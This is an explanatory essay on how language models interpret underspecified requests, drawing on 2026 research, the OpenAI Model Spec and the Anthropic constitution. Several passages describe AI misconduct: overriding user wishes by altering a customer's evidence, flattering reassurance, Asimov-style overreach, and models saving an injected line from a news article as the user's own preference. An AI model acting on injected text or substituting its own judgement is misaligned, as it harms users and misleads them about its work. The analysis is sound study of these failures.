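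Wen and colleagues measured the effect on nearly 900 questions from three existing benchmarks. They used a language model to remove the same kinds of detail, then checked the results by hand. DR Tulu, a second research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both versions of each question. A judge model graded every answer on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. With all the details removed, scores fell by 60% to 65% on one benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Removing scope or technical terms generally lowered scores more than removing preferences.

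One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Other omissions did no harm. When a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema no longer mentioned severity, the answer still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

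No agent could have worked out that the first question was about tonsils. The lower score therefore reflects missing information, the first of the four causes of a disappointing result, and is not evidence of poor reasoning. But readers of the reports had little reason to suspect a problem, because the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for did not change significantly. It went from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and for DR Tulu it stayed at about half, which was already poor. Someone who checked the citations would have found the report on coughing up blood about as well supported as the one on tonsils.

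With all the details removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. Only GPT-5.4 asked the user about it in more than 2% of runs. The agents' search terms also came less often from the user's question and more often from no visible source, which Wen and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on what the model learned in training. The agents jumped between aspects of a topic more often and found more new documents, but didn't use them more in later searches. More searching could not help much because only the user knew the missing fact.

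### The limits of writing everything down

A longer prompt can supply what a short one leaves out, but models may then miss more of the stated requirements. Yang and colleagues tested this by stating more and more of their requirements at once. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, since a description that is easy to skim may need formatting that another requirement forbids. Models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81 percentage points less likely to use analogies and examples when the prompt contained many other requirements.

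Even if a model meets 85% of requirements on average, few of its responses may meet all of them. If it has a 0.85 probability of meeting each of 19 requirements, and misses are independent, it meets all 19 about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹). Even at 98.7% each, it meets all 19 only 78% of the time.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations in which users stated requirements at different points. The models met between 84% and 93% of ordinary requirements, such as those about tone, audience or scope, however many there were. But they met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements and in only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. In a companion test of format rules, over conversations of four to ten turns, the models followed a rule from the opening message as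 often as one from the latest, so they had not simply forgotten what users said early on.

Vasileva (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that failures were nearly independent, so small chances of a miss compound as in the calculation above. Asking models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct themselves or try five times helped them meet only one or two more constraints. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, satisfied all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. However, these constraints were stranger than most users' wishes. For example, a prompt might ask for exactly three paragraphs on renewable energy without the letter "e".

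Multiplying the chances of following each rule may not fully explain why models fail when given many rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write short essays that followed between ten and 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with ten rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If each rule had stayed as easy to follow as it was in the ten-rule essays, about 77% of the 40-rule essays would have obeyed every rule. The extra rules must have made one another harder to follow, which is unsurprising when a short essay has to include dozens of required words.

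The limit seems to be rising. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 dropped below half at two constraints and GPT-5.5 at seven. None of these experiments shows the limit for the newest models, and few users give a model 40 rules for one page. The results are most relevant to developers who have added an instruction to their system prompts after every complaint.

Length alone may do little harm. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave a coding agent standing instruction files of 25 to 500 lines, each with a rule to start every function with a certain comment. File size had no detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule. Most of the added text had nothing to do with the comment, whereas in Eliav's essays every added line was another demand on the same few paragraphs. The number of demands on a single response probably matters more than the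 number of words in the context. However, a single easy rule is a weak test, and compliance varied considerably between coding tasks.

Extra text can also fail to help even when the model follows it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied the standing files that software teams write to tell coding agents about a project. The agents followed the instructions in the files, but the files did not significantly raise the share of tasks the agents completed, and they increased costs by more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study of three projects, also found no measurable gain in correctness. However, Gloaguen and colleagues had rewritten many of their task descriptions to make them precise enough to test, which left fewer gaps for the files to fill. The files might help more when a prompt is only a few words long.

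### Choosing what to say

Stating only selected requirements works better than listing them all. Yang and colleagues built a program that searched for the best subset to state, leaving out those the model met by default. Compared with prompts that stated 19 requirements, the resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter and raised the average rate at which Llama 3.3 met the full set by 3.8%. The employee can't run such a search for a single report. A developer can, but a model update may change which requirements need stating, so the developer has to keep testing the unstated ones too.

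AI companies have also begun to recommend shorter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to describe the outcome they want and leave the model room to choose how to reach it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt from Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, which was wrong for users who wanted thorough comments. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code. That instruction is shorter and more adaptable, because the surrounding code is evidence of what each user prefers. A coding evaluation may not measure whether users liked the resulting comments better.

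For individual users, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving the reason for a request, including the larger task, who it is for and what they need. The employee could write, "My manager has two minutes to decide whether to approve this budget. Make the report shorter." This implies not only a length but also that the costs should stay and the history of the project can go. A stated purpose can cover requirements like these even if the user hasn't noticed them, provided the model can infer them from general knowledge.

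Knowing a report's purpose doesn't give the AI facts that only the employee could supply. For example, her manager may read reports on a phone, where a wide table is unreadable. The AI can't infer this from the purpose, and the employee may not think to mention it until the manager complains.

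## Reading a request too literally or too freely

A model could not have known from the employee's prompt that her manager reads reports on a phone. But people also imply a good deal that they don't state, and a listener who knows how conversation works can infer it. A model reads a request too literally when it infers too little of what the user implied, and too freely when it infers wishes the user never had.

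### From words to meaning

Taken literally, "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about a person's abilities. A dinner guest who said "Yes" and kept eating would have answered truthfully but missed the request. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker means. He argued that conversation relies on a cooperative principle, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as the assumption that the other party is trying to communicate sensibly. Grice divided the principle into maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), say only what they have good reason to believe (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner).

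People often seem to break these maxims. A listener who still assumes that the speaker is cooperating will look for a further meaning that makes sense of the remark, which Grice called an implicature. The dinner guest can reason that the speaker already knows he can lift a salt cellar, so her question would be pointless if she only wanted an answer but makes sense if she wants the salt. The phrase is so familiar that people understand it without going through these steps.

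Requests at work can take more effort to interpret. Suppose the employee types, "My manager's meeting is at three, and the summary is still four pages." She has made no explicit request, but the model can assume that both statements relate to shortening the report. "Still" implies that four pages is too long. The meeting time would be irrelevant unless the manager had to read the summary first, so it serves as a deadline. She is asking for a much shorter summary soon.

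She could also withdraw that implication without contradicting herself by adding "so I've asked to postpone". Grice treated being cancellable in this way as a mark of implicature. A model can therefore draw the right conclusion from one sentence and still need to revise it after the next.

Listeners can also infer meaning from what a speaker leaves out. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex performed at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The listener is expected to infer that the performance was dull, because a friend with something nice to say would have said it. This requires comparing Betsy's answer with the answers she could have given.

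Bayes' rule, used earlier to work out how an added phrase shifts the odds between intentions, also applies to this kind of inference. Suppose it is equally likely that all of the totals in a report are wrong or that only some are, and a colleague then says that some are wrong. If a person who knew that all were wrong would say "some" 5% of the time, and a person who knew that only some were wrong would say it 90% of the time, the chance that all of them are wrong falls from 50% to about 5%.

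To infer what a request implies, a model needs to know how people usually use phrases such as "can you", which it learns in pre-training. It also needs the relevant facts about the situation, which have to be in the context, and a fair estimate of what the user might have written instead. Its later training also has to favour acting on the implied meaning, because a model could identify that meaning correctly in a quiz and still respond to the literal words when given a task.

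### Two opposite errors

A model reads a request too literally when it does only what the words say, even though the user's purpose calls for something else. It reads a request too freely when it substitutes a result it rates as better, without enough support from the user's words or the context. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives an example of reading too freely. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model responds with ethical questions to consider before any planning. OpenAI counts this as a violation because the user asked for a plan.

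Correcting one of these errors can easily produce the other. Suppose the employee asks a model to correct the spelling in a letter to a client, and the last line thanks the wrong company. The model fixes only the spelling, and she sends the letter. The developer of the writing tool hears about this and adds a line to the system prompt: "Fix any mistake you find, not only the kind the user mentions."

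The next day she asks for the same correction to a customer's written statement, which she needs for a complaint file. The delivery date in the statement doesn't match the order record, and the model now changes it. But the statement is evidence, and the dispute may be about that date. If the developer removes the new line, the model will stop changing customers' statements, but it will also leave the next wrong company name uncorrected.

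The two requests are worded almost identically, but the employee may change her own letter as she likes and has no right to change what a customer wrote. A general instruction to be more or less literal therefore can't work for both cases. The model could correct the spelling each time and mention the other mistake without changing it, which adds one sentence to its reply. This stops working if the model finds a dozen doubtful points in every document and reports them all.

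Users will probably also catch one of the two errors more often than the other. The employee wrote the letter and had a chance to notice the wrong name. The altered date looks like something the customer wrote, and she would have to compare the two versions to find it.

### How well models infer what people mean

Language models were once poor at inferring what people imply. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Ruis and colleagues showed models a question with an indirect reply and asked whether the reply meant yes or no. For example, "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" means no. People answered about 86% of these items correctly, while many models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained on varied examples of instructions did much better, and GPT-4 matched people when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

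Tamkin and colleagues found something similar in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2023). People and models had to infer a task from a vague instruction or a few examples, such as whether to sort sentences by the kind of subject or by the location. Only models that were both very large and trained with human feedback approached or exceeded human accuracy. Both studies suggest that pre-training alone did not lead models to use what they knew about what people mean. This fits OpenAI's view that InstructGPT's training unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had.

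By 2026 the better models had largely caught up with people on short test items. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Mandarin, using some short scenarios written for testing and some items from existing dialogue. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% on the purpose-written English items. On yes-or-no items like those of Ruis and colleagues, it scored 86%, about the same as people had in 2023. The other models did much worse on the yes-or-no items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 65%, even though Llama scored 95% on purpose-written items about indirect requests and similar remarks.

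The models did worse on longer conversations. In scenes from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, the eight models recognised irony 54% of the time on average, compared with 66% in the purpose-written items, though Gemini's score fell only from 97% to 95%. Cao and colleagues also compared the models' mistakes with those of native speakers and found that, in conversation, the models were more prone to take remarks literally. Telling a model to consider the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced the share of errors that came from literal readings, while telling it to think step by step slightly raised that share.

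These scores probably understate what current assistants can do, because the researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning and did not test the strongest models from any of the leading American companies. However, a multiple-choice test is easier in one way than interpreting a real prompt, because the implied meaning is already among the listed answers.

Models can also score well on these tests by relying on what is usually true. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score on inferences from "some" to "not all". But two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered every item of this type correctly without seeing the sentence they were supposed to interpret, so their scores are weak evidence that they inferred anything from the speaker's choice of words. On naturally occurring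 implicatures, every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance. These are all older open models, so the results are more useful as a warning about the tests than as a measure of today's systems.

### Literalness as a design choice

A model that understands an implied request may still not act on it, because its developers decide in training how far it should go beyond the wording. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its prompting guide for GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more freely what people wanted, so prompts that had worked on older models might need rewriting. OpenAI added that a single firm sentence was usually enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

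Anthropic gave similar advice a month later for its Claude 4 models. It had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and it told developers who wanted the extras that earlier models added unasked to request them. For example, a developer who wanted an analytics dashboard with many features should say so instead of asking only for a dashboard. How literally the models read prompts changed again between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, so a prompt that suits one release may need changes for the next.

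A more literal model is not necessarily less capable. Both companies presented the change as an improvement in control, and for developers it often is. Someone whose system prompt serves thousands of customers can test a literal model, see what it omits and add an instruction that it will reliably follow. If the model improvises, the developer has to guess what it will add. But the employee with her four-word prompt won't test anything, and she benefits when the model works out what she left unsaid.

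The same model often serves both of them, and it can read one part of a request more literally than another. In its guide for GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to describe the outcome and let the model decide how to reach it. This combines a strict reading of the goal with a free choice of means, which works as long as the developer has described the goal correctly and does not care about the means. It would not have protected the customer's statement, where the means (changing a date) was the problem.

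### How developers tell models to read requests

OpenAI's revised Model Spec of 29 October 2026 puts faithfulness to human intent first among its five values. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary, OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails to use its abilities "where they are most needed", in cases its users did not foresee. It also says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's control over their own affairs by replacing their judgement with its own.

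OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, then leave the decision to the user. Someone who asks for help sending an angry email may regret it later. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its forecast of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz welcomes the extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. In his summary, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and check with the user when she might not stand by the request after thinking it over.

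OpenAI also limits what a model may infer. The Spec sorts defaults by how users can change them, and a hint is enough to override the weakest, called guidelines. In the April 2025 version, for example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). But OpenAI explained in March that users can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that any change is visible. The October revision keeps this arrangement. According to Newsroom America, a user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not infer that she wants one by guessing what she would like to hear.

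This limit matters because a model that reads a request freely can flatter the user as well as override her. If the employee asks whether her report is ready to send and plainly hopes it is, a model could read her question as a request for reassurance. The model may be right about her mood, but reassurance would still leave her worse off if the costs in the report didn't add up.

Anthropic also addresses this problem in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models. Among other things, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a user's immediate desires, meaning the specific results she wants from the exchange, neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow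 of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

A user's final goals are the reasons behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds, though it need not fix them. Background standards are requirements she might not think to list, such as staying in the programming language she is already using. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions. If the programmer wants the bug fixed in a way Claude has reason to think is poor, Claude can object but should then do it her way.

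Anthropic's guidance gives sensible results for both the letter and the customer's statement. The employee's final goal is a letter that will not embarrass her, so Claude should point out the wrong company name. The customer's statement is evidence, and an unstated standard forbids altering it. The guidance works in these cases because Claude can tell from the documents which standard applies. It would help less with a standard that only one office uses.

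The two companies agree closely on what counts as a good reading of a request, but they teach it differently. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened this difference. In March, OpenAI defended its use of detailed rules. It accepted that a capable model can often work out correct behaviour in fields with objective criteria, such as mathematics, but argued that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It added that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable and act more independently.

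Reading a rule for its spirit has its own dangers in more capable systems. In an earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz granted that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps. He doubted it would be enough once systems became much more capable and followed the logic of their instructions further. His example was Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots end up steering human history. They get there by extending a rule against harming individuals into a duty to protect humanity, and each step in that reasoning can look faithful to the rule's purpose.

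### Context and memory as evidence of intention

Earlier conversations can help a model avoid both errors by showing what a particular user tends to mean, but they can also mislead it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the old and new versions of the Spec, OpenAI now wants its models to carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat them. Models should also distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. Mowshowitz adds that they should not overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of the current request.

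One of the Spec's examples resembles the case of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. A user who asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI treats placing the order at once as a violation, because it ignores the earlier request. Flatly refusing is also a violation, because it gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

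Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example is open to this criticism because the earlier request covers the new one exactly, the user is present, and asking takes a few seconds. The answer would be less obvious if he had made the earlier request a year ago and ordered dessert five times since, or if an agent were placing his weekly grocery order while he slept.

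OpenAI's models still fall short of the new Spec, and the company has measured the gap for an earlier version. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 for compliance on a set of test scenarios. Those tests came seven months before the new rules on context and memory. They also cover everything from safety limits to tone, so the overall score doesn't show how often a model misreads what a user wants.

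A user's earlier statements can mislead a model about what the user wants now. In *When Context Changes* (2026), simulated users stated a preference, later replaced it, and then asked a question that depended on the current one. After one change, models gave the current preference in 88 of 120 dialogues. In another 120 dialogues, the user also remarked that they still thought about the old option when comparing choices, and the number of correct answers fell to 25. Some of these errors are understandable, since a person who says this may be having second thoughts. But the user had not gone back to the old option, and a careful listener would have asked or kept to the latest decision.

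A model can also apply a stored preference to questions the user never had in mind. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. The models' memory contained a few relevant facts about the user and, in some runs, the line "Prefers short, simple answers". Two other models judged whether each answer included the information the user needed to decide safely, and an item counted as missing only if both agreed.

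| Model | Answers missing critical information, without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Yet a short answer did not have to omit anything vital. In one question, a user with an attached garage wanted to keep a generator out of the rain, which creates a risk of carbon monoxide poisoning. Gemini's 23-word answer still warned him to keep the generator at a distance. Someone who asks for short answers wants less to read, and leaving out a warning about a deadly gas takes that request far too literally.

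The same line in memory, a preference for brevity, also led some models to read requests too freely and decide for the user. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether a family with two young children should fly to Edinburgh or take the train. Without the preference, the models almost always set out the considerations on each side. With it, Gemini just picked an option in 38% of cases and DeepSeek in 33%, though GPT-6 Luna did so in only 3%.

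A model may remember things about a user that did not come from the user. Cahyono also had the models summarise a news article containing one line, addressed to AI assistants, that described a preference for very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time, and 93% of Gemini's later answers and 84% of DeepSeek's lacked critical information. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it. The models that saved it failed to distinguish the user's words from other material, which OpenAI asks for.

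Cahyono then tested two remedies on prompts that combined a memory describing the user as anxious and fond of brevity with a question ending in a plea to keep things simple. The first remedy told the models never to leave out anything that could change the user's decision, and to say so when they had shortened an answer. This made most of the gaps visible but restored less of the missing content. Gemini's answers still lacked critical information 58% of the time, down from 68%. In the second remedy, the model first listed what the user had to know, using only the facts and the question, and then considered the user's preferences. Four of the five models restored more of the missing information this way.

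## When a model should ask and when it should assume

Even a model that interprets requests sensibly will sometimes find several plausible meanings. In the earlier example, 60% of the people who typed "Make this report shorter" wanted a one-page summary, 30% wanted a tighter version of the whole report, and 10% wanted the appendices dropped. The model can assume the user wants the summary and write it, or it can ask a clarifying question to find out what she wants before it acts.

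### Comparing the costs

A question is worth asking if the mistakes it prevents would burden the user more than the question does. Suppose the employee loses 5 minutes to a wrong result, and reading and answering a question takes her 1 minute. If the model's best guess is wrong 40% of the time, she loses an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes when it guesses. Asking takes her only 1 minute, so it is the better choice if her answer makes her meaning clear.

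With these costs, the two options break even when the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the employee mentions that her manager has two minutes, that chance falls to 10%, guessing costs half a minute on average, and the model should just write the summary. Guessing also wins if she can put a bad draft right in 2 minutes, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. But suppose an agent will send the report to her manager before she sees it, and a mistake would cost her 50 minutes of apology and repair. Asking is then better even at a 10% chance of error, because guessing costs 5 minutes on average. (Whether the agent has permission to send the report at all is a separate matter.)

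The choice of question matters too. If the model asks only whether to drop the appendices, one user in ten says yes and gets what she wants. For the rest, the model still has to guess between a summary and a tighter version of the whole report. It ends up wrong 30% of the time, so the user loses 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 minutes on average, which is worse than if the model had asked nothing. A question that lists all three possibilities takes 1 minute and settles which one she wants.

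The model has options besides asking and guessing silently. It can write the summary and add a line saying it assumed she wanted a single page, so that she catches a mistake before forwarding the report. Or it can supply both a summary and a tighter full version, which together suit 90% of users. The table compares the four responses, again with invented figures, in minutes.

| Response | Cost up front | Chance of a wrong result | Cost if wrong | Average total |
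|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0 | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| Ask, then write | 1 | 0% | – | 1.0 |
| Guess and state the assumption | 0.1 | 40% | 2 | 0.9 |
| Supply two versions | 0.6 | 10% | 5 | 1.1 |

The last three are so close that small changes in the situation would reorder them. If the employee is in a meeting and can't reply for an hour, asking becomes the worst option. Stating an assumption helps only if she reads it while she can still undo the result, so it doesn't help once an agent has sent the mail. Giving her two versions works better for a page than for a large program, because two versions of a large program are hard to compare.

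In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a procedure a model can follow. The value of a question is the expected result after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected result of acting now. The model asks only if this value outweighs the burden of asking. To estimate the value, the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then works out how each possible answer to a candidate question would change these probabilities.

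Dong and colleagues tried the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. This ignores the stakes, since 80% confidence may be enough to name an animal in a guessing game but too little to diagnose a disease. The procedure depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right, and someone has to put a number on how bad a mistake would be, as the researchers did in these experiments.

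A model can also be very unsure about something that makes no difference. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on planning problems where a human operator knows facts that the agent doesn't. An optimisation program computes exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so no one has to judge whether a question was worthwhile. A good agent identifies the few facts that would change its decision and asks only about those. By this standard, the employee's model shouldn't ask whether her manager is in the London or the Leeds office, even if it has no idea which, because the summary would be the same.

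### Finding out what a user wants

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how well models do this in conversation. Each task had a full description, such as buying a particular toy excavator for children aged three and over, but the assistant never saw it. A second language model, playing the user, could see the description but opened with a much vaguer request, such as "I need something to keep him busy". The simulated user's preferences grew more specific as the conversation went on, and the assistant could learn about them only from the user's replies.

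A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this kind of problem mathematically. The hidden state is the real task and whatever the user has in mind so far. The assistant observes only the conversation, so it has to choose each move from what it has inferred, taking into account how that move will affect what the user says next.

After every turn, the researchers opened a separate conversation in which the assistant ranked 15 candidate tasks. One was the real task and the others were close variants, such as other products from the same Amazon search. The list never appeared in the main conversation, so the assistant couldn't use it to decide what to ask. The main conversation ended when the assistant committed (declared itself ready to start work) or after 15 turns. The researchers counted the task as recovered if the assistant ranked it first when the conversation ended.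 Random choice would succeed about 7% of the time.

With the vaguest requests, the average recovery rate across 14 models was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work such as drafting a property offer, and 32% for computing tasks such as installing software. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single result, 61% on the computing tasks. When given a full description of what a shopper wanted, all 14 models ranked products well, scoring between 81% and 88%, so lack of skill at the work does not explain the low figures for shopping.

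Some models committed to an answer very early. GPT-5.4 did so after one or two turns on average in all three settings, while the Gemini and Claude models took four to six. Longer conversations did not always lead to the right answer, however. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine turns and still identified the right product only 16% of the time.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, who identified the right product 48% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 22% to 32% range, because the people received clearer requests and the test covered only five products. On the same five products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37%. The people's lead over the median model is large, but their lead over GLM-5.1 is within the margin of error. A second measure gives partial credit for ranking the right product near the top and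 deducts a little for each turn. The people scored lower than all 14 models on this measure, so their wrong answers were further off than the models'.

The researchers' next test is better evidence that the models' questions were the weak point. They gave the models the transcripts of conversations that people had conducted and asked them to pick the product. The median score rose to 49.5%, from about 25% when the models had conducted the conversations themselves.

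These results come from models with reasoning switched off or set to the lowest level, whereas many people use models that work through a problem before replying. Reasoning might lead a model to ask another question before choosing a product, since "something to keep him busy" fits so many. Companies have also released stronger models since the experiment, so it can't show how often current assistants, used normally, mistake what someone wants. However, reasoning is not a sure remedy. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on ambiguous questions, found that a model does not need an explicit reasoning mode to clarify well, and that models which eventually reached the right meaning did not always ask efficiently or stop at the right time.

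The simulated user affects the scores as well. When Dai and colleagues stopped its wishes from developing during the conversation, all three models they tried did better. In a check with real shoppers who each had a past purchase in mind, models identified the product 41% of the time, compared with 42% with simulated users. GPT-5.4 talked with the real shoppers for about 12 turns before committing, so its early commitment in the main experiment may have been a response to very vague opening messages more than a fixed tendency.

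Reinforcement learning on the shopping task raised Qwen3.5-9B's recovery rate from 15.2% to 23.6% and slightly shortened its conversations. It had a larger effect on the share of conversations in which the model was confident and wrong, which fell from 53% to 19%. This may matter more to a user than the extra correct answers, because a model can use low confidence as a signal to ask a question or state an assumption.

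### Noticing ambiguity and answering anyway

Models can often recognize that a question is ambiguous but still answer it without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when given the same questions to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and asked a clarifying question at most about 5% of the time.

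The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct flags came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The answering task also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged questions. And the models were old by 2026; the newest was GPT-4.1. Still, the research agents described earlier rarely asked about missing details either. Giving the tested models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them ask even less, although the passages could not show which film the user meant.

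Su and Cardie suggest that training produces this behaviour by rewarding whatever raters find helpful. The InstructGPT procedure, in which a rater compares single replies to one prompt, shows how this could happen. Suppose one reply to "Make this report shorter" is a finished summary and the other is a question about length. The rater doesn't have to give the report to a manager and never sees the better summary that the question would have led to, so the finished summary looks more helpful. A reward model trained on many such comparisons will give questions low scores. Automatic checks can have the same effect. If a program grades only the first reply, a guess that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 points on average, and a question scores zero.

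Su and Cardie argued for this explanation but did not test it. The available evidence is indirect and comes from researchers who changed the training and got different behaviour. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to, using a score that rewarded correct answers and penalised questions. One trained model asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time. The task was narrow, but the result shows that a model can learn when to ask if its training scores the whole exchange. It does not prove that other models answer without asking because their training scored single replies.

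### Coding agents

Coding tasks give firmer evidence of whether questions help, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real bug reports and feature requests, removing details such as error messages. Coding agents then worked from the full version, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who could supply the missing details.

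The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned asking. When the researchers required them to ask, the agents solved up to 74% more tasks than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Getting agents to ask only when necessary was harder. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a short report and decided whether to ask. A neutral prompt told it that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one that asking was critical to success.

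| Model | Asked needlessly: neutral prompt | Asked needlessly: strong prompt | Failed to ask: neutral prompt | Failed to ask: strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 3% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 36% | 81% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 6% | 97% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 4% | 31% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 93% | 57% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

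The strong prompt mostly made Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more questions, whether or not they were needed. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when told that asking was critical, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. A developer who adds "ask if anything is unclear" to a system prompt can't assume that the agent will distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones.

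The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, started asking immediately and asked six questions, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. It obtained about as much information as the Claude models did.

For *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), researchers took 750 small programming problems and removed the goal, removed a constraint such as the sorting order, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89% of the clear versions but only 9% of the altered ones when it had to guess. Vague terms lowered performance the most, perhaps because a phrase like "clean up the list" is harder to recognize as incomplete than a problem with no goal.

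ClarEval told eleven coding agents to ask questions, so it measures how well they ask, not how often they would ask unprompted. GPT5-Coder found the most missing constraints, 95%, on average between the first and second turn. It tended to put all its questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder found 64% and took almost a turn longer, because it would ask about one detail, wait for the reply, and then find that it needed another. A message with four questions takes longer to read, but the user has to return to the conversation only once.

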